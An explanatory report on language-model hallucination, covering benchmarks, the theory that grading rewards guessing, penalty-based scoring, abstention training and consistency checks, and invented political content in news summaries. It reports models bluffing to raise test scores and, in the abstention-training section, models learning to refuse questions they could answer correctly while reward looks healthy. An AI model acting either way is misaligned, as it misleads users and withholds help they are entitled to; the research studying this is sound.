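When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Claude 4.1 Opus had led with only 36% of its answers right until Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out. A year later, Fable 5.2 got 79% right on a version without the easiest questions.

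Most of that progress has come from greater knowledge, and models have not consistently become more likely to decline to answer. Among Anthropic's summer releases, for example, Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly on the older version of the test, against 65.4% for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score didn't change.

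Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, declined to answer far more often than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that the model answered 50% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, compared with 63% and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Their net scores were almost the same, at 42 and 43.

Argon's rate then fell from 15% to 4% when Artificial Analysis switched to v1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly moved, from 51% to 50%. Argon's accuracy changed little, so the fall probably had more to do with the questions than with the model. When a model makes so few errors, a few faulty questions can account for much of its rate. September and November figures therefore can't be safely compared, even for the same model on what appears to be the same test.

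News reports often leave out details of this kind. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The benchmark's page lists a 4% rate for Carbon at the medium setting, but that is a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. At the high setting, that rate was 11%, and Carbon answered between 4% and 5% of all questions wrongly. A reader who sees only the headline can't tell which of these figures the 4.2% refers to.

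### Conversations with citations

People usually ask chatbots follow-up questions rather than single quiz questions, and the chatbot can often search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots in conditions closer to this, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

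The model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then searches the web for evidence, opens the sources and reads their full text. This combines the two families of test, because the model starts without a document but has to supply one that supports what it wrote. The method resembles the "according to" standard of Rashkin and colleagues, but uses a program instead of annotators.

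The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives the main results:

| Model | Web search | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | About 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | About 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus's hallucination rate, but the rate was still high, even though this was the best system in the study. A model with a search engine can still describe a real court ruling wrongly. Fan and colleagues also found that hallucination gets worse as a conversation goes on, because early errors lead to later ones. If a model invents a ruling in its first reply and the user asks how the judges justified it, the model is likely to also invent the reasons.

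These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. Both models also date from late 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better. The Decoder gives the figures as a share of "cases", which could mean claims, replies or conversations. In the Mill Lane summary, changing the unit was enough to raise the rate from 25% to 100%.

### Why the same model can look good and bad

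In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro got very different results on two tests within a few weeks. It ranked first on FACTS, a set of tests from Google DeepMind (2025), scoring 68.8%, but had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience.

The two numbers are compatible because the FACTS score rises with every correct answer, while the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. A model that gets 69 out of 100 questions right, gets 27 wrong and declines 4 has an accuracy of 69% and a hallucination rate of 87% (27 of 31). Gemini 3 Pro answered many questions correctly but rarely declined to answer the others.

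The tests also cover different tasks. FACTS averages scores on four: answering from a supplied document, answering from memory, answering with a search engine, and answering questions about images. None of the fifteen leading models tested reached 70%, and they generally scored lowest on images. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, when using search and 35% fewer when answering from memory. The average can hide differences between tasks, as when a model is excellent with documents but poor with images.

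Background knowledge can help a model in one test and hurt it in another. A model that knows when the Mill Lane library opened earns a point in a closed-book test, but adding the date to a summary of the report counts against it in a grounded test. Some annotators put such additions in a separate "benign" category because readers accept or even welcome them, but a checker that only compares the summary with the document will treat the date like any other unsupported claim. This might partly explain why Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the smaller Haiku on Vectara's leaderboard, though errors by the detector could also explain a gap of two points.

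A model's hallucination rate can also vary with its setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on AA-Omniscience was 4% at medium and 11% at high, a larger difference than most between models on Vectara's leaderboard. A company that tests a model at one setting and runs it at another to save money may get quite different behaviour.

### Tests that experts design and others can repeat

A hospital can't use a general test to find out how often a model will be wrong about its patients. Norman and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination tests should be specific to a field, open to inspection and repeatable. They also want experts to help design each test from the beginning. In their own trial, the automatic measures penalised a physician for not citing sources, a problem that a doctor could have warned them about beforehand.

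The trial was too small to be strong evidence for the whole proposal, but it shows that a measure can look reasonable to its designers and still rank a competent professional below a chatbot. Comparing a few expert answers with the models' answers is an easy way to catch this problem, and any test could include it.

Some newer tests are specific to a profession. Harvey, a company that makes legal AI, worked with Artificial Analysis on the current version of a test with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against set criteria, and the test also compares the work with the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Limiting this rule to material hallucinations partly addresses Reiter's complaint that most tests treat trivial and serious errors alike, although someone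 must still decide which errors are material.

Repeatability is harder to achieve because it conflicts with secrecy. Outsiders can check whether test questions are fair only if testers publish them, but developers can then train on the published questions, deliberately or by accident, and scores will rise without the models becoming more reliable. Tests that search the live web are also hard to repeat, because a page that supported a claim in February may have changed or disappeared by November, so the same answer could get a different verdict.

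As a compromise, Artificial Analysis keeps the main set of AA-Omniscience questions private and publishes a smaller set chosen to give similar results. Across 86 models in October 2026, the correlation between net scores on the two sets was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Outsiders can read the public questions and run them on their own models. If a developer trains on those questions, its model should score noticeably better on the public set than on the private one.

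## Why do models state what they have no evidence for, and what reduces it?

When Claude Fable 5.2 didn't answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 57% of the time, although it could have declined. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute this kind of behaviour to pretraining and grading. They argue that pretraining leads a model to make false statements about facts it had no chance to learn, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

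Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. A revised version of the paper, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment on newer models.

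### Why pretraining leads to errors

The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors, which isolates the errors that come from learning to predict text. Real training text contains many errors, and models repeat some of them.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging one. They imagine a test called "Is-It-Valid", which takes half its statements from the training distribution, all of them valid, and picks the other half at random from the plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors, that counts as judging it valid. Otherwise the model has judged it an error. They then prove that

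$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. *δ* measures calibration as the difference between how often the model produces the statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

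For example, suppose the only plausible statements give the birthdays of a town's 1,000 residents, and the training distribution mentions each resident equally often. The model learned 800 of the birthdays in training, so it gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000. It has no information about the other 200 birthdays, so for each of those residents it spreads 1 in 1,000 evenly over 365 dates, or 1 in 365,000 per date.

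There are 364,000 false birthdays, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. The model assigns each of the 200 true birthdays missing from its training data a probability just below that, so it misclassifies all of them as false. They make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated, so *δ* is 0, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 20% minus about 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model writes about these 200 residents 20% of the time and almost always gives the wrong date.

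The model could avoid all these errors by writing "I don't know" instead. It would then write "I don't know" 20% of the time, although that answer never appears in the training text. This raises *δ* to 20%, and the formula no longer implies any errors. Pretraining discourages this solution, because a model that gives the 200 true birthdays no probability receives a very large penalty whenever one of them appears.

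Kalai and colleagues show that if *δ* is large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would reduce its training penalty, so a well-trained model should have a small *δ*. The 2025 paper reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

The theory also avoids a dispute about whether a hallucination is a false statement or an unsupported one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, had no separate notion of truth. It counted anything the training documents could contain as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated if it wrote something that wasn't in Wikipedia. The distinction matters less in the newer version, because training text without errors can't support a false statement.

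### Facts that appear only once

The birthday example assumed that the model had never seen 200 of the birthdays. In practice nobody has a list of the facts missing from a model's training data, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how common they are. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is 20 out of 100.

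Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If *N* is the number of training examples that state such a fact, the singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday.

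"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a good approximation only for large datasets. With perfect calibration, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 18.0% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for one million, because it subtracts a correction that is much larger for smaller datasets. The paper also proves that an efficient method can get close to the limit, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% for 100 million examples.

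The number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many others never appear, just as the birdwatcher's single sightings indicated how many species were still unseen. The model does not necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong.

This fits the familiar pattern that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data, but do badly on birthdays that appeared only in an obituary, if anywhere. Kalai and colleagues also mention notes from town meetings as a likely source of facts that appear once, so a model without the newspaper report would probably do badly on the Mill Lane library. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

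However, the result depends on three strong assumptions: each fact is independent of the others, there is only one way to state it, and the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions people ask. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the last two assumptions fail. But real facts often have some pattern, which helps a model. For example, a person's name is a clue to when they were born.

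### Other sources of error

The theory of rare facts doesn't explain invented references very well. Authors publicise their papers on web pages and CVs, so a title usually appears several times, yet models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the problem is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Letter counting is a clearer example of an error caused by a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. It receives the word in pieces such as *D*, *EEP*, *SEE* and *K* rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and got the right answer. More training data about rare facts wouldn't have helped.

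A third cause is false training data, such as the websites that credit Andrew Carnegie with the Mill Lane library. The theory excludes this cause by design.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" during post-training, and post-training does reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because developers choose models and methods by their test scores, and most tests give a refusal zero, the same as a wrong answer. On such tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing has an expected score of 0.01 and refusing has a score of 0.

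"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations should get a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a hallucination on WildBench too.

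Kalai and colleagues also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a closed-book test with 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions normally, then again with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
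| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate when both models get the instruction, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often.

The table also shows that GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred when told to guess, and got about 6 of them right and 56 wrong. Without that instruction, it therefore gives up one right answer for every nine or ten wrong ones it avoids, which most users would probably accept.

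There is less direct evidence that grading makes models guess. The comparison shows that a model that guesses scores better on accuracy, but it doesn't show that developers would have built more cautious models under different rules. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". The AA-Omniscience test has penalised wrong answers since November 2025, and leading models have not consistently become more likely to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues could reply that they would expect this, because one test with a penalty can't outweigh many without one.

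### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and state the scoring in the question. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *c* of being right then has an expected score of

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

if it answers. This is positive only when *c* is larger than *t*, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline.

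| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The Nature version mostly uses an equivalent rule, in which a wrong answer scores 0 and declining to answer scores *t*. It is easier to explain that "I don't know" gets 75% of the credit than that a wrong answer loses three points.

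Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for a system that can decline to answer, and the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question and using such penalties in the mainstream tests that developers already care about. When the penalty is stated, the same model can adjust to different penalties. Otherwise, a model that often declines does best under one penalty and a model that often guesses does best under another.

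Anthropic already uses a simple version. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports a net score like AA-Omniscience's. This score corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which may be fine for trivia but is far too low for an elevator's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues cite this card and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as evidence that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models.

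Kalai and colleagues also stated the scoring rule to four models on SimpleQA: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose. With a penalty of 1, telling the models about it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty in the prompt evidently helps, but these models were still much too confident.

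The proposal has other weaknesses, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be, so a test that always states a threshold is unlike ordinary use. The three categories also don't cover a useful reply such as "I'd guess autumn, but I'm not sure", and they treat every error as equally bad. The scoring also depends on the grader's accuracy. Language models that grade answers sometimes accept long but wrong ones, even in mathematics, and when they do, bluffing still raises the score.

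### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucinating. They define the correct answers by a function *f*, which gives exactly one correct output for every possible input *s*. If *h*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the model after stage *i* of its training, then

$$h \text{ hallucinates} \iff \text{for every } i \text{ there is an } s \text{ with } h^{(i)}(s)\neq f(s)$$

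One wrong output at each stage is enough, so this is a very broad definition.

Their proof uses a method called diagonalisation. Imagine a list of all the models in some class that a computer could enumerate, including every stage of their training, and a list of all possible questions. Now choose the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and two possible answers, it might look like this:

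| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **red** | blue | red |
| Model 2 | blue | **blue** | red |
| Model 3 | red | red | **red** |
| Correct answer | blue | red | blue |

Every model gets the question in bold wrong. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, and a computer can in principle work out the correct answers by running the models. A stronger version of the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

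The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on ordinary chatbots. It constructs the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, so it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about questions people ask, or how often. It also counts "I don't know" as wrong unless *f* requires it.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. If declining to answer is allowed, this system would never hallucinate. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining and that match the distribution of their training text.

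The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether declining counts as an error. The chatbot in the counterexample avoids errors completely, but hardly anyone would want it because it can answer only a fixed list of questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that found a similar trade-off. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

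### Signals of whether a name is familiar

A model can decline to answer at the right time only if it has some internal indication of what it knows. Anthropic research published in 2025 found one in a version of Claude. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes it as a circuit that produces "I don't know" by default. When the model recognises a name, another signal switches this circuit off and the model answers.

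The "known" signal can fire for a familiar name even when the model lacks the particular fact, and the model then makes something up. This could explain invented birthdays like the ones DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, since a researcher's name appears on many papers that seldom mention a date of birth. This is only a plausible guess, because Anthropic studied a different model.

This model had learned to decline but sometimes failed to, which suggests that a lack of such training isn't the only reason models guess. Hallucinations about moderately well-known people might also be more of a problem than those about complete strangers, because strangers' names wouldn't trigger the signal.

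Asking a model how confident it is may not reveal such signals. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that the confidence a model reports depends more on how committed it is to an answer than on whether the answer is correct.

### Retrieval for missing knowledge

A model that lacks a fact can look it up. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in the HALLUHARD test. Retrieval also helps with facts that have changed since training and with facts that appear in only one or two places, such as the Mill Lane closing date.

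Kalai and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for declining to answer still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help much with mistakes such as miscounting letters, where the model already has all the information it needs.

Whether search makes a model refuse more questions depends on the instructions developers give the model. If they let it fall back on what it learned in training when the search fails, it can still answer some questions, and can still hallucinate. If they tell it to answer only from the retrieved documents, it should decline whenever the search misses the right page, even if it learned the answer in training. The number of answerable questions it refuses then depends on how good the search is, so no single figure applies to every system.

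*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a way to train search agents to decide for themselves whether to answer. Before training, the developers estimate how often an earlier version of the model answers each question correctly. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, while the reward for declining depends on that estimate. A further penalty applies if the model's overall refusal rate is wrong, which should stop the model from learning to decline everything.

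### Training a model to decline

When developers use penalties as a training reward, there is a real risk that the model will learn to refuse everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for saying "I don't know" to multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. These figures imply that it answered at most 67.5% of the questions correctly before and about 49% afterwards. It lost up to 19 right answers per hundred questions while avoiding 22 wrong ones, a much worse trade-off than GPT-5-mini's on SimpleQA.

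IBM's Granite-3.3-2B did worse, never declining when the reward was −0.5 and declining every question when it was 0.3. On open-ended questions, the same training failed to reduce hallucination because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that there were hardly any examples to reward.

*KARL* (2026) also found that with fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, the model declined too often early in training and didn't recover.

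Che and colleagues explain this collapse mathematically. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers instead of declining. The reward's effect on the model's tendency to answer is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is one half but only about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001. Once a model has almost stopped answering, the reward can barely change its behaviour. Developers usually add a second term that pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, but they prove that this term's effect contains the same factor and so shrinks too.

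The collapse happens only if the model would lose points on average by answering everything. The model then learns to decline from the hard questions, and because the same weights handle all questions, it starts declining easy ones too. As it does, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, so a developer who looks only at the reward would think training was going well.

Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. They picked 500 trivia questions that the model could answer, and after ten training steps its median probability of answering them had fallen from almost 1 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In three repeat runs, they removed the rewards for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. This is good evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. A 7-billion-weight model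 also collapsed within ten steps, but in the single run they tried, it recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

Che and colleagues designed the mixture of questions to meet the conditions for a collapse, so the result doesn't show that such collapses are common. Other researchers have reduced hallucination with a penalty of 1 without runaway refusals. Che and colleagues think those training sets may have had enough easy questions that answering earned more reward on average than refusing.

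Their own remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and also report its confidence. The developer then decides which answers to withhold when people use the model. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r* is the reported confidence, the reward is

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-r)^2$$

The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but without the first term a model could still score higher by getting worse. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 gets an average of 0.79 from the last two terms. If it becomes right only 10% of the time and reports 0.1, it gets 0.91, because almost certain failure is easier to predict. The first term prevents this if *α* is larger than 1. Che and colleagues used 2, which makes the averages 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher. In their tests, the small model's accuracy rose from 43%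 to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to around 80%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state and didn't test whether the model could report it in words.

A developer may still want one model that adjusts to whatever threshold the user states, as Kalai and colleagues propose. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because the model behaved almost the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a standard step in the training method.

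The method samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. For example, the model might answer wrongly twice and decline to answer twice. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers then gives rewards of −1, −1, 0 and 0, which the method turns into −1, −1, 1 and 1. A penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9, −9, 0 and 0, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size, so the results are also −1, −1, 1 and 1. Che and colleagues identified a similar flaw, in which the method treats every penalty as 1 once the model has almost stopped answering.

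He and colleagues dropped the division. They also gradually shrank the rewards for high thresholds during training so the largest penalties wouldn't dominate it. With these changes, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights did respond to the threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

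Going by these averages, right answers fell from roughly 55% to 41% of all questions, and wrong answers from 26% to 10%. At the strictest setting, the model declined about 14 questions per hundred that it would have answered correctly at the loosest. It also reached only 81%, well below its 90% target.

The method worked least well on factual questions, the kind that most often produces hallucinations, and its average result understates this weakness. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the SimpleQA test, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, whereas on school mathematics it always met the threshold. He and colleagues note that errors on factual tests often come from missing knowledge. Larger models may do better.

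### Checking whether answers agree

A developer can also look for signs of guessing without retraining the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, and the disagreement alone suggests that it was guessing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this kind of hallucination "confabulation", in which a model lacks the knowledge and gives answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent across attempts.

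Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in Nature in 2024, measures this disagreement. A program asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "It closes in March" and "The closing month is March" count as the same answer. If *p*(*C_k*) is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

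$$SE=-\sum_k p(C_k)\ln p(C_k)$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question of when the Mill Lane library will close, with no report to work from. Four answers are March, three are June, two are September and one is December. The semantic entropy is about 1.28. If nine answers were March and one were June, it would be 0.33, and if all ten were identical, it would be 0. The developer picks a cut-off, and the system declines to answer, or warns the user, when the entropy is above it. A lower cut-off catches more hallucinations but also blocks more correct answers.

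Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler version on their four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system declined to answer. The table shows the results without a stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Share of right answers lost |
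|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 8% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Opus. But it also made the models decline 3 to 13 questions per hundred that they would otherwise have got right. For Gemini, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, which is the incentive problem Kalai and colleagues describe.

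When the question included the scoring, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty above zero. All four also improved at zero, but through a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined.

Checking for agreement takes more computation than answering once, since even the simple version needs two answers and a judgement of whether they agree. Kalai and colleagues attribute the experiment's $2,778.56 cost to how much the models reasoned. The method also can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. A model that learned the Carnegie story from dozens of websites would give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, with a semantic entropy of 0.

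## What is political hallucination?

Political hallucination is politically slanted content that a model adds to its output without any basis in the source. Unlike an invented closing date for the Mill Lane library, an invented quotation from a politician can help one side of a dispute. The idea comes from *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to get a model to write a neutral summary of slanted news reports. The researchers noticed that some models added slant that was not in the reports.

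### Neutral summaries of slanted news

AllSides, an American website, shows how left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets report the same event, together with a neutral summary written by experts. These summaries take a long time to write, so Lee and colleagues tried to automate them. They collected 3,564 sets of three articles, one from each part of the political spectrum, and used AllSides' summaries as the standard of neutrality. They kept 1,188 of the sets for testing.

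Framing bias is a slant that can mislead readers even if every statement in a report is true. It takes two forms. Informational bias comes from the choice of what to include. When President Trump held back military aid to Ukraine, for example, a right-leaning headline added that the administration had "corruption concerns" and was complaining about a media "frenzy". Lexical bias comes from the choice of words. The same headline called the aid "stalled", which sounds worse than "on hold". After a fatal shooting in Portland, one outlet wrote about a "suspect" and a "protester", while another called the same two people a "gunman" and a "victim".

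Centre outlets also have some framing bias, because their editors choose what to report. A model therefore can't produce a neutral summary just by copying the centre article.

### A score for slant

To compare models, Lee and colleagues needed an automatic measure of framing bias. They used a list of English words that people had rated for valence (how positive or negative a word is) and arousal (how intense it is). The score for a summary takes four steps:

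1. Remove every word that also appears in AllSides' neutral summary.
2. Of the words that remain, keep those with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35, which are clearly positive or clearly negative.
3. Add up the arousal ratings of these words.
4. Average the totals over all the summaries in the test.

If *Ŷ* is the set of words in the model's summary, *Y* the set in the neutral one, and *v*(*w*) and *a*(*w*) are the valence and arousal of a word *w*, the score for one summary is

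$$\text{bias}=\sum_{\substack{w\,\in\,\hat Y\setminus Y\\ v(w)>0.65\ \text{or}\ v(w)<0.35}} a(w)$$

Suppose the neutral summary is "The council voted to close the Mill Lane library", and a model writes "After a brutal meeting, the council voted to close the beloved Mill Lane library". The new words are "after", "a", "brutal", "meeting" and "beloved". Only "brutal" and "beloved" are strongly negative or positive. If their arousal ratings were 0.8 and 0.5, the summary would score 1.3, their sum.

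The first step accounts for events that are grim however one describes them. Even a neutral report of a terrorist attack will contain very negative words, and "riot" may be the accurate word for what happened. The model can use any word from the AllSides summary without a penalty.

To validate the score, Lee and colleagues showed people 50 pairs of summaries and asked which summary was more biased. Three people judged each pair, and the majority agreed with the score 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges were graduate students from outside the United States who had no leaning in American politics. This reduced the risk of partisan judgements, but outsiders may miss slant that depends on background knowledge. They may also rely more on emotional wording, which is what the score measures.

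The score can't show which side a summary favours. A summary that calls the council brutal and one that calls its critics brutal would get the same score.

### What the models added

Lee and colleagues tested six summarisers. LexRank copies whole sentences from the articles, and the other five write their own. BART-CNN was trained on summaries of single articles, and BART-Multi and Pegasus-Multi were trained on summaries of several articles at once. NeuS-FT was trained on the AllSides data. So was NeuS-Title, the model the study proposed, but it writes a neutral headline first and then a matching summary, because headlines tend to show an article's framing clearly.

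The study also measured faithfulness with a program called FeQA, which checks whether questions have the same answers in a summary as in its source.

| Summariser | Bias score (lower is better) | Faithfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The source articles themselves | 10.40 | – |
| BART-Multi | 8.61 | 21.1% |
| Pegasus-Multi | 7.51 | 22.2% |
| LexRank | 4.76 | 53.4% |
| BART-CNN | 3.32 | 58.0% |
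| NeuS-FT | 2.85 | 58.5% |
| NeuS-Title | 2.53 | 46.0% |

The two multi-document models had the most bias and the lowest faithfulness, which was surprising because they were trained to combine several articles. Lee and colleagues read some of the models' summaries and found political content that did not appear in any of the source articles.

In one case, the source reported that Trump had attacked a "phony" BuzzFeed story and the mainstream media's coverage of it. According to the summary, he condemned "dishonest" and "fake news" outlets in a series of tweets. It quoted him as saying in one tweet that the media was "working overtime" to make the story look true, and in another that it wanted people to think the president was "trying to hide something". Neither quotation was in the source. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had probably memorised such language from its training data.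 The quotations are easy to believe because Trump often talks this way.

Another set of articles described a phone call in which Kellyanne Conway, a White House counsellor, seemed to threaten to look into a reporter's personal life. According to the summary, the White House had threatened to fire the reporter over her coverage of Trump's "controversial son-in-law", who does not appear in the source articles. The summary also attributed Conway's denial to Katie Holmes, the name of an actor.

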